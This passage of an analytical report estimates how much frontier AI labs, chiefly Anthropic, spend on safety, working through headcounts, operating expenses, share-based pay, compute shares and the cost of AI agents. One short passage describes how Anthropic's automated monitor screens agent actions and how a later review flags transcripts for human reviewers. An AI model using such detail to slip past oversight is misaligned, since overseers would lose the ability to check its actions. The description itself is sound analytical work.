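A more serious objection was that labs are often willing to publish safety work but rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. Suppose a lab finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. The analyst asked whether better filtering of public material could solve this, and the critic answered that a solution would require non-public data.

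The method also gives every publication the same weight, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year. The analyst acknowledged this and suggested weighting papers by number of authors. This would track staff time more closely but still leave out unpublished work. If the lab in the example kept all its capability research secret the following year, safety's share of its publications would rise from 40% to 100% even if its staff and budget stayed the same.

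## What the total budget contains

To carve out safety spending, an estimator multiplies the safety teams' share of headcount by the lab's budget. Company accounts and press reports contain several totals that could be mistaken for a year's spending. For Anthropic, the largest is more than 90 times the smallest. Even the correct total includes both staff costs and much larger expenses that have little to do with how many people work on safety.

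### Staff costs at three companies

Epoch AI has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
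|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) | 4,100 (42%) |
| Inference compute | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) | 2,700 (28%) |
| Staff | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) | 2,900 (30%), including other costs |
| Other | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) | |
| Total | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |

If 10% of the staff at each Chinese company worked on safety and earned average pay, they would account for $4.8 million of staff costs at MiniMax and $7.2 million at Z.ai, or 1.5% and 2.3% of total spending. Applying the 10% headcount share to total spending would instead give about $31 million for each company.

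The staff-only figures, like the salary method, leave out computing, but they show that the people counted in the carve-out account for little of its result.

Neither company's budget is a close guide to a large American lab's, because both had few customers to serve. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the period and Z.ai had $27 million. Inference took up a much larger part of Anthropic's budget.

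### Two totals for the same year

Epoch's $9.7 billion figure for Anthropic's spending is based on an article in The Information, a technology news site. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which add up to $9.7 billion. The same article reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch treats as research compute. It also reported a gross margin of 40%, meaning that Anthropic kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Epoch treated the other 60 cents, or $2.7 billion in total, as inference compute.

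Reuters' review of the draft prospectus later put operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, 30% more than Epoch's total. At a headcount share of 3%, the carve-out rises from $291 million to $380 million with no change in the safety work. (The two shares derived earlier from Glass.ai's count of Anthropic were 2.2% and 3.8%, so 3% is a convenient figure between them.)

Computing accounts for little of the gap. Epoch's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion, and the prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $2.4 billion is in staff and other costs. Some of it may be share-based pay, which cost Anthropic $1.2 billion in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The projected loss was EBITDA, a profit measure that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and companies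 often leave share-based pay out of the EBITDA they report. Epoch intends its totals to include share-based pay, but it warns that the accounting is uncertain because the reports are second-hand, and it calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". Estimates should now use the prospectus figure.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure made up 53% of Anthropic's operating expenses, or $8.95 billion out of $17.0 billion.

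On November 2, Anthropic filed an amendment to its prospectus with third-quarter results. The table takes its revenue and operating results from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Operating expenses | 3% of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
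| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $192 million |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $10.6 billion | $317 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $17.5 billion | $526 million |

If the headcount share stays at 3%, the carve-out's estimate nearly triples in six months. Anthropic was hiring quickly, so its safety teams may have grown, but they are unlikely to have nearly tripled.

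Anthropic's costs are rising so fast that estimates of its annual budget vary widely with the period used. It was $12.65 billion in 2025. Doubling the first half of 2026 gives $34 billion, the 12 months to September come to about $39 billion, and four times the third quarter is $70 billion. A 3% share would therefore range from $380 million to $2.1 billion. The budget should cover the period when the staff were counted, so Glass.ai's March count should be compared with first-quarter spending and the September headcount of 5,300 with third-quarter spending.

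Operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion between the second and third quarters, and computing accounts for most of the increase. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research page, gives third-quarter compute and infrastructure costs as $9.9 billion. The page's ratio of revenue to compute implies about $5.6 billion for the second quarter, so these costs grew by about $4.3 billion.

Part of that increase may reflect higher prices. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter computing included $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, and that this cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. A safety team could therefore run the same experiments on the same number of chips and appear to cost more. It is debatable whether the team should bear any of the extra cost. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, which is a reason to charge the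 premium to the commercial side and price safety experiments at the long-term rate.

Another $2.0 billion of third-quarter expenses came from Anthropic's donation-matching programme, and no cash left the company. The carve-out counts 3% of that, or $60 million, as safety spending. Some of the donations may eventually pay for AI safety research at charities, but that amount doesn't depend on how many safety researchers Anthropic employs.

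Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations. For the first nine months of 2026, it was a profit of $4.1 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That implies adjusted expenses of $29.2 billion, compared with $34.5 billion in the official accounts. The adjusted total usefully excludes the donations, but it also leaves out a large part of what Anthropic pays its researchers.

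OpenAI had published no comparable accounts by late October. It had filed confidentially for a share sale, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has postponed the listing until next year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, discusses an OpenAI income statement with $34 billion of costs and calculates that nearly half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Until OpenAI publishes audited figures, an estimate of its safety spending needs a wide range for both the budget and the staff count.

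### The cost of having customers

Operating expenses include everything a company spends to win and serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* tries to separate these costs for the first half of 2026. The cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the official accounts. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion of the compute bill, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

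The last figure is the nearest thing to a research compute total for Anthropic, but it is an outside estimate. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and serving. The $5.93 billion also includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. Some of that work is research, since Claude writes most of the company's code, but some is not, such as summarising contracts for lawyers.

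Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing and about 14% of its operating expenses. The 14% is less than the 25% of the budget assumed in the earlier hypothetical example, so inference compute inflates the carve-out less at Anthropic than the example suggested. Inference could take a larger share later, because a chip shortage has limited how many requests Anthropic can serve.

Anthropic also pays cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs, and 66% after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The difference is about $3.1 billion for the half year, more than it cost to serve paying customers. Sales and marketing costs were 16 times what they had been a year earlier.

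Serving paying customers, partner fees and marketing together came to about $5.5 billion in six months, roughly a third of operating expenses. At a 3% headcount share, the carve-out counts $164 million of that as safety spending.

Removing these costs leaves about $11.5 billion for research and development, administration and everything else. An estimate that uses this smaller total also has to exclude salespeople from the staff count, as with the research budget earlier.

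Some commercial costs are related to safety. For example, a filter that checks customers' requests for signs of weapons development uses computing power each time it runs. Anyone who counts such filters as safety spending should add their cost directly, because applying the headcount share to the entire commercial budget would give the right amount only by chance.

Some costs of safety are lost revenue, which doesn't appear in operating expenses. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express, and the delay may have reduced sales. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Blocking them sooner would have reduced revenue, but only part of that loss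 would count as a cost of safety, because some of these customers were breaking commercial terms rather than doing anything dangerous.

### Net losses, commitments and equipment

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, and $72.4 billion of that was a change in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss even though it had not spent that money.

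Adding the net loss to revenue would overstate Anthropic's six-month spending at $97 billion, almost six times its operating expenses. At a 3% headcount share, this would put safety spending at $2.9 billion instead of $509 million. Anthropic's cash position is inconsistent with the $97 billion figure. As thezvi points out, by June 30 the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

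The problem extends beyond one half year. Hindustan Times reports the same kind of charge for 2023 ($1 billion), 2024 ($5.4 billion) and 2025 ($34.3 billion). The newsletter capefearadvisors describes an OpenAI income statement with a gap of about $40 billion between the operating loss and the net loss, and attributes the gap to similar revaluations.

Compute commitments are even larger. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Three per cent of that is $27 billion, more than twice the company's total spending in 2025. About half of the money is due after 2030, and some contracts run to 2045. Anthropic or its supplier can cancel some of the contracts. Either side can end the SpaceXAI agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once initial periods finish in early 2027.

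The commitments will become operating expenses as Anthropic uses the computing, so an estimator who includes both will count the same spending twice. The $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September looks more like an annual budget, but Anthropic expects to pay it after the year in which anyone counted the safety staff.

An estimator can also count spending on computers twice when a lab owns them. Suppose a lab buys chips for $1 billion and expects them to last five years. Its accountants spread the price over those years as depreciation, at $200 million a year. An estimator who adds the purchase price to operating expenses that already include depreciation counts $1.2 billion in the first year and $2 billion over the five years.

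Either method works alone. Operating expenses are usually better, because they count computing in the year it was used. A cash total that includes equipment purchases would make safety spending jump in the year the chips arrived and fall the next, even if the safety team ran the same jobs in both years. If the lab rents its computers, operating expenses already include the rent.

### Pay and company shares

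Multiplying staff costs by the headcount share assumes that safety staff receive average pay. No lab appears to publish what it pays its safety researchers. They could earn more than the company-wide average, which includes recruiters, office managers and junior salespeople, who probably earn less than someone with a doctorate in machine learning. But a broad definition of safety staff includes content reviewers, who may earn less than the average.

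The earlier formula for the cost ratio also works for pay alone. If the 10% of employees who work on safety earn twice as much as everyone else on average, they receive 18.2% of staff costs. That would raise their pay from 1.5% to 2.8% of total spending at MiniMax, and from 2.3% to 4.2% at Z.ai. Both results are still far below the carve-out's 10%.

Share awards make staff costs at Anthropic larger and harder to measure. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. Dividing the $2.2 billion by 5,300 employees gives about $415,000 each for six months, before salary. The salary method's allowance of $600,000 a year per safety researcher is therefore probably much too low for Anthropic, although share awards may vary widely between employees.

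Even the $2.2 billion leaves out most of what Anthropic has promised its staff. Most of its restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, require about four years of service and also depend on the company's share offering going ahead. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic had recorded no expense for these units by June 30 because it did not yet consider the offering probable under the accounting rules. If the offering had taken place that day, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion for work that employees had already done. It expects to record another $23.7 billion, or roughly $4.5 million per employee, over a weighted average of about 2.1 years.

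An employee's recorded cost also depends on when they joined. Accountants generally value a stock award on the day the company grants it. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. The same number of shares could therefore cost several times as much in the accounts if Anthropic granted them after the May valuation. A safety team full of early employees might make up a smaller fraction of payroll than of headcount, even if its members own more valuable stock than their newer colleagues. The effect is weaker if a lab sets awards by dollar value, since new employees then receive fewer shares.

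People can reasonably disagree about whether to count share awards as safety spending. They are a cost to existing shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company afterwards, and a lab that didn't offer them would have to pay higher salaries. But they use no cash, and a higher share price raises the cost of new awards without paying for any more research. A donor comparing a lab with a nonprofit, which has no shares to give, may care more about how many researchers are working than about what their shares are worth. An estimator can give the total both with and without share awards.

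Anthropic's share offering will distort its accounts for that quarter because it will trigger a charge for awards that employees earned over several years. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that Anthropic planned to begin trading on November 19, which would put the charge in the fourth quarter of 2026. If the charge were $2.9 billion, allocating 3% of it to safety would add $87 million to that quarter's safety spending. An estimator should spread the charge over the periods in which employees did the work.

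## Compute per safety researcher

Research compute made up 42% to 59% of the three budgets that Epoch AI broke down, so any estimate of safety spending depends heavily on how much of that compute safety researchers use. A common objection to the carve-out is that they use far less than their colleagues in pretraining and reinforcement learning. If so, the resulting estimate is too high, even with the cost of serving customers removed.

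Anthropic's 6% figure for safety work seems to support the objection, but outsiders can't confirm this because they don't know how many safety researchers the company has.

### Anthropic's sample week

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 17, 2026, Anthropic proposes that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing, and how well they oversee their AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own by writing and running programs. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the 6% comes from the computing measure and covers the week of July 13 to 20.

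The 6% describes computing jobs rather than people. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it counted computing under capability when the work advanced safety and capability equally. A training run that improved a model's honesty and usefulness equally would therefore add nothing to the 6%. If another 10% of research compute went to such work, crediting half of it to safety would raise the figure to 11%.

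*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish accounts of their computing, counting any job that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The rule is strict because Dean and Larsen want to slow capability research, and a lab under a limit would be tempted to relabel that research as safety work. Using this rule would lower the estimate of safety spending and give a minimum.

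The proposal includes a made-up disclosure in which capability research takes 64% of a lab's computing, other research takes 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse take another 4%. The remainder serves customers or sits idle. If only the other research counts as safety research, safety's share of research compute is 5.9%. Counting the classifiers too nearly doubles it, to 11.1%.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. Soni, Raj, Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* all describe the 12% as safety's share of the computing used in AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6%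 to 12% depending on the type of research, which fits this second reading. (She says the computing went to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than the work Infobae lists.) The second reading is almost certainly correct, since only EconoTimes reports the first.

AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of Anthropic's research compute, because the 12% of it that went to safety would then exceed the 6% of all research compute that did. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research compute was 4%. One possible reason safety's share was higher in AI-driven research is that people still direct the largest training runs, so the AI-driven portion consists mostly of smaller experiments.

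A single week is a short sample because safety's share of computing can change even when the safety teams run the same jobs. If a lab uses 6 units of computing on safety, 34 on other experiments and 60 on a frontier training run, safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share rises to 6 of the remaining 40 units, or 15%. Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements and to let outside evaluators monitor them, which would help with both the short sample and the lack of an independent check.

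According to Raj, Anthropic warned against reading too much into the number. It called compute an imperfect measure of a lab's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as frontier training. This is close to the objection to the carve-out, and Anthropic can see its own records. But Anthropic was speaking about safety research in general and didn't say how much computing each researcher uses.

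### Turning a share of compute into a ratio

The compute ratio is research compute per safety researcher divided by research compute per other researcher. Let C be a lab's total research compute and N its number of research staff. Safety accounts for a fraction a of the compute and a fraction h of the research staff. (In the earlier formula for the spending share, h was a fraction of the whole company.) The average safety researcher uses aC ÷ hN, and the average researcher outside safety uses (1 − a)C ÷ (1 − h)N. Dividing the first by the second removes C and N:

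Compute ratio = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]

The ratio is 1 when safety's share of computing (a) equals its share of research staff (h). With Anthropic's figure of 6% for computing, safety researchers use less computing per person than their colleagues only if they make up more than 6% of the research staff.

| Safety's share of research staff | Compute ratio if safety uses 6% of research compute |
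|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.57 |
| 6% | 1 |
| 3.4% | 1.8 |

The objection is right if safety makes up 20% of staff, because a safety researcher then uses about a quarter as much compute as a colleague. If the share is 3.4%, the objection is wrong, and the carve-out would give safety too little research compute. But the 3.4% comes from Glass.ai's count of all staff at four labs, and safety's share of research staff is probably higher.

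Calculating h for Anthropic requires the number of safety researchers and the number of research staff. The field survey counted 40 safety researchers, and Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff. The table also includes an invented figure of 300, in case both counts are far too low, and two invented totals for research staff. If Anthropic's workforce grew at a steady rate, it had about 4,300 employees in mid-July, so either total is possible.

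| Safety researchers | Compute ratio with 1,000 research staff | Compute ratio with 2,000 research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 119 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The first row is the least believable. Anthropic's 6% includes all safety jobs, no matter who ran them, so dividing that compute among the survey's 40 full-time researchers overstates how much each used. Glass.ai's broader definition may include security staff who never run experiments, which would make compute per researcher look too low. Ideally, h would be the fraction of all researchers' time spent on work Anthropic would classify as safety.

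Anthropic complained that Glass.ai's count of its safety researchers was too low. If that is right, more people share the same 6% of computing, which strengthens the case that each uses less than their colleagues. Equal use per person would imply only 60 safety researchers in a research staff of 1,000, or 120 in a staff of 2,000. The ratio of computing per safety researcher to computing per colleague at Anthropic is therefore probably below 1, though the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 0.8 from 0.2.

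How Anthropic classifies dual-purpose work could also change the answer. At a staff share of 10%, the ratio is 0.57 if safety used 6% of research compute and 1.1 if it used 11%. Dual-purpose work should be counted the same way for staff and compute, because including an engineer's dual-purpose work in h but leaving the compute for it out of a will understate compute per safety researcher.

Even a low ratio can mean a lot of money per person. Tom's Hardware estimated $5.93 billion for Anthropic's research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, and six per cent of that is $356 million. Over those six months, that is $3.0 million each for 119 people or $1.2 million each for 300. These figures are rough because they apply data from one July week to the preceding half year and include some internal use that isn't research. But they are far above the $300,000 used in the salary method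 as a researcher's entire cost over six months.

### Why some jobs need so much more computing

Researchers often estimate the arithmetic in a training run from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a finished model takes about two. The table applies this rule to invented but realistic jobs.

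| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretrain a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Give that model 1 million tasks in reinforcement learning, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Train a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Test the large model on 10,000 questions, with 5,000 tokens per answer | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
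| Fine-tune a model with 9 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In this table, pretraining the large model takes more than four million times as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the small one. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate the text of each of the 64 million attempts before it can be used for training.

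Much safety research uses jobs like the last three. Someone studying how a model comes to deceive its users can often start with a small model, which takes less compute to train and is easier to analyze. Testing whether a finished model will help with a weapon requires running the model but not training it. These jobs can need much more compute, though. A test in which agents work for days on a simulated computer network uses far more tokens than a list of questions, and a team that wants to know whether a safeguard survives reinforcement learning may have to do a good deal of that training.

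Many people work on a pretraining run, so the difference per person is smaller than the difference per job. The imaginary lab from earlier has 250 research staff, 40 of them in safety, and spends $900 million on research compute. If safety uses 6%, that is $54 million, or $1.35 million per safety researcher. The other 210 researchers use $846 million, or about $4 million each, so the compute ratio is 0.34.

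But that average may hide large differences among the 210. If 30 of them run the frontier training and the big trial runs before it, at a cost of $600 million, they use $20 million of compute each. The remaining 180 use $246 million, or $1.37 million each, which is almost exactly what a safety researcher uses. In that lab, the objection holds for colleagues in large-scale training but not for most of the other researchers. The carve-out still gives safety too much research compute, because it depends on the average.

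An older estimate suggests that final training runs don't explain the whole difference, so an estimator can't just remove them and divide the rest by headcount. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about $5 billion, and that most of it went to experiments and other training rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. That was before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, so the split may be different now.

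If final runs took a fifth of Anthropic's research compute and none of that counted as safety work, removing them would raise safety's share only from 6% to 7.5%. With 10% of staff working on safety, the compute ratio would then be 0.73. It would reach 1 only if final runs took 40% of research compute. Whether part of a final run should count as safety work is a separate question.

### A cheap project and a larger one

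Anthropic ran a very cheap safety project in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety research problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a forum. Over a combined 800 hours, they closed 97% of the performance gap the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

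The agents used about $18,000 of computing. At the salary method's $600,000 per person a year, the two researchers cost about $23,000 for their week, so the computing for even this highly automated project cost less than the staff for a small human effort. The imaginary lab's carve-out assigned each safety employee $900,000 of research compute, enough for 50 such projects a year.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a common example of safety research that needs a lot of computing power. Released in 2024, it is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. DeepMind trained them on the activity of its Gemma 2 models and estimated that this took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

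DeepMind trained that version on 8 trillion tokens, so the six-operations rule gives about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². This agrees with the Gemma Scope paper's statement that the project took over 20% of the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. That total is less than 0.3% of the invented pretraining run in the table. On chips that perform 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour each, those operations would cost about $90,000.

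Besides using chip time, DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity to disk for Gemma Scope. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping all of it would cost about $450,000 a month. An estimate based only on chip time would therefore leave out most of the project's cost. For Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much.

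Neither project used nearly enough computing to account for Anthropic's 6%. To use $3.0 million of computing in six months, each safety researcher would have to run more than 160 projects like the one with nine agents, or 33 like the first Gemma Scope at $90,000 each. Either Anthropic has many more safety researchers than Glass.ai found, or some of its safety work involves testing and training its largest models, and probably both are true. If a few large jobs account for most of the 6%, safety's share of research compute could change a lot from month to month even if the number of safety researchers stayed the same.

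### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A lab's promises about computing can be even less informative than its staff count. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over the next four years. The team lasted less than a year. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, citing her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

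If OpenAI had kept its promise in the simplest form, an estimate based on headcount would have put safety spending far too low. A team with 3% of the research staff and 20% of the research compute has about 8 times as much compute per person as the rest of the research staff. But the team didn't receive the promised compute, so anyone who used the pledge to measure safety spending would have overestimated it.

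Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the safety team might have received much less than 20% of the computing the company used. The pledge covered computing secured by mid-2023, and the company's computing was growing quickly. For example, if a lab had secured 100 units and promised a safety team 20 of them, spread evenly over four years, the team would get 5 units a year. If the lab used 50 units for research in the first year and doubled that every year, the team's share of research computing would fall from 10% to 1.25% by the fourth year.

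Records of actual use would settle such disputes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He wants to make it possible to slow AI development, but the same reports would give an estimator the value of *a* for every participating lab.

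Dean and Larsen describe the records such a system would need. For each research job, the lab would log the type of chips and hours used, the code and data, the job's owner, and the agent that started the job, if one did. Knowing each job's owner, a lab could calculate compute per researcher directly, without the ratio formula. It could also report the median, which would show whether a few people running very large jobs account for most of the difference.

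Sorting the jobs would still be difficult. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit errors to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead them. If that means 6% of a lab's computing, the sorting would be accurate enough to check a cap on capability research but not to measure safety research, whose total share at Anthropic is also about 6%.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a rule for sorting the jobs and treat activities that use little computing as negligible. That is sensible when the purpose is to restrict computing. An estimate of safety spending needs to add pay separately, because otherwise it would leave out the full salary of a researcher who spends the year on theory or on reading a small model's outputs.

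### Research done by AI agents

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni. That is more than five times its number of employees. Agents don't appear in a headcount, but they use compute, and some do safety research.

The nine-agent project, which cost $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, gives a rough idea of what agents cost. At that rate of $22.50 an hour, an agent running all year would use about $197,000 of computing. If each of the imaginary lab's 40 safety researchers kept five agents running all year, safety's research compute would rise from $54 million to about $93 million, while its share of research staff would stay at 16%.

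At the same rate, 30,000 agents would cost $5.9 billion a year. Anthropic's actual cost could be much higher or lower, because an agent that edits a few lines of code costs less than one that launches training runs, and many agents spend time waiting for jobs to finish. Still, the figure is large enough that ignoring agents could leave out a major part of a lab's research effort.

Agents can raise or lower the compute ratio, depending on who uses them. Anthropic's 12% figure allows a limited comparison. If safety researchers make up 10% of research staff, their AI-driven work uses 1.2 times as much computing per person as that of other researchers. If they make up 20%, it uses a little over half as much. In the first case, safety researchers would rely on agents more heavily than other researchers, even if they used less research compute overall.

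Counting agents as staff wouldn't help much, since one agent may run for a minute and another for a week. It is simpler to record the computing they use. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, the part that goes to things like computing instead of people. As agents take over more of the work, that share should rise, and a staff count will cover a smaller part of what a lab spends.

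This change is already under way at Anthropic, which is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, according to its *When AI builds itself*. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the speed-up.

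Anthropic's monitoring of its agents is an extreme case of safety work that needs few people. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it made more than a billion decisions in August. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Raj reports that only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A staff count would include the reviewers and the engineers who maintain the monitors, but it would not change if the number of agents and the cost of monitoring them both doubled.

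## Safety work that shares frontier training runs

A lab's computing records can show which team started a job, but not which other teams relied on the result. A researcher looking for signs of deception in a finished model relies on the pretraining run that produced it, which the lab will have charged to another team. An estimate of safety's share of spending may therefore be too low if it counts only the jobs safety teams start.

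When a training run serves both product and safety work, its cost is a joint cost. The incremental cost of the safety work is the extra amount the lab spends because it does that work. The stand-alone cost is the full cost of everything the safety work uses, including the training run. Anthropic's 6% figure is closer to an incremental cost because it leaves out computing that served safety and capability equally.

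### Safety goals inside training

Models acquire much of their safe behaviour in post-training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a troublesome request, criticises its answer based on a written list of principles, and then revises it. Engineers fine-tune the model on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Those choices train a scoring model for reinforcement learning.

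OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model is shown OpenAI's safety rules and generates examples of reasoning that apply them to particular requests. OpenAI filters out the poor examples and fine-tunes the model on the rest without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall them. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a grading model that can see the rules scores the answers.

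Both methods use the same pretrained model, training software and cluster as product work. The extra costs are the additional tasks, the grading and the people who write the rules. Neither company appears to have published these costs, but the hypothetical training run from the previous section gives a sense of scale. If 5% of its reinforcement learning tasks concerned safety, they would take about 5 × 10²² operations, or roughly $70,000 of chip time at the price used for Gemma Scope. Pretraining the model would cost about $33 million. The $70,000 figure is too low because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but the extra cost would still be small compared with the shared cost of pretraining.

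Some safety costs arise in pretraining. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is changing its pretraining data to improve alignment, and that it assesses how significant new algorithms affect safety and monitoring before using them in training. Suppose an algorithm would cut the cost of a $1 billion run by 5%, but a lab rejects it because it would make the model harder to monitor. The lab would spend $50 million more on the run, and its accounts would show that money as ordinary pretraining spending.

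Preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers people prefer, is the hardest part to classify. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers hired by the lab judge the model's answers, and the lab trains a scoring model on their judgments. Vox described this in 2023 as a standard technique for both improving AI and making it safer. A worker may choose an answer because it is accurate, polite and free of dangerous instructions. The scoring model reduces these reasons to one number, so there is no record of how much each contributed to the training.

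Sorting training tasks by subject helps only slightly to separate safety work from other work. A question about the safe dose of a medicine tests both whether the model avoids harming people and whether it is accurate, which customers pay for. Sorting by the lab's motive is no easier. A lab that cared only about profit would still train its model to refuse to help with bombs, to avoid lawsuits. An estimator could count that training as safety work because of its effect, or exclude it because the lab would have done it anyway, and should say which.

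Anthropic now has a practical reason to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Mathur reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety research are exempt, so Anthropic will have to decide whether a given preference-training project qualifies for the exemption. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that the company makes this distinction itself.

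### Research and tests on a finished model

Interpretability researchers and evaluators use models that have already been fully trained, and their own work adds comparatively little to the cost. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, the interpretability project described earlier, used roughly $90,000 of chip time and a large amount of storage. At the same chip price, training the 9-billion-parameter model it studied would have cost about $600,000. DeepMind had already trained that model for other reasons, so the $600,000 counts toward the project's stand-alone cost but not its incremental cost.

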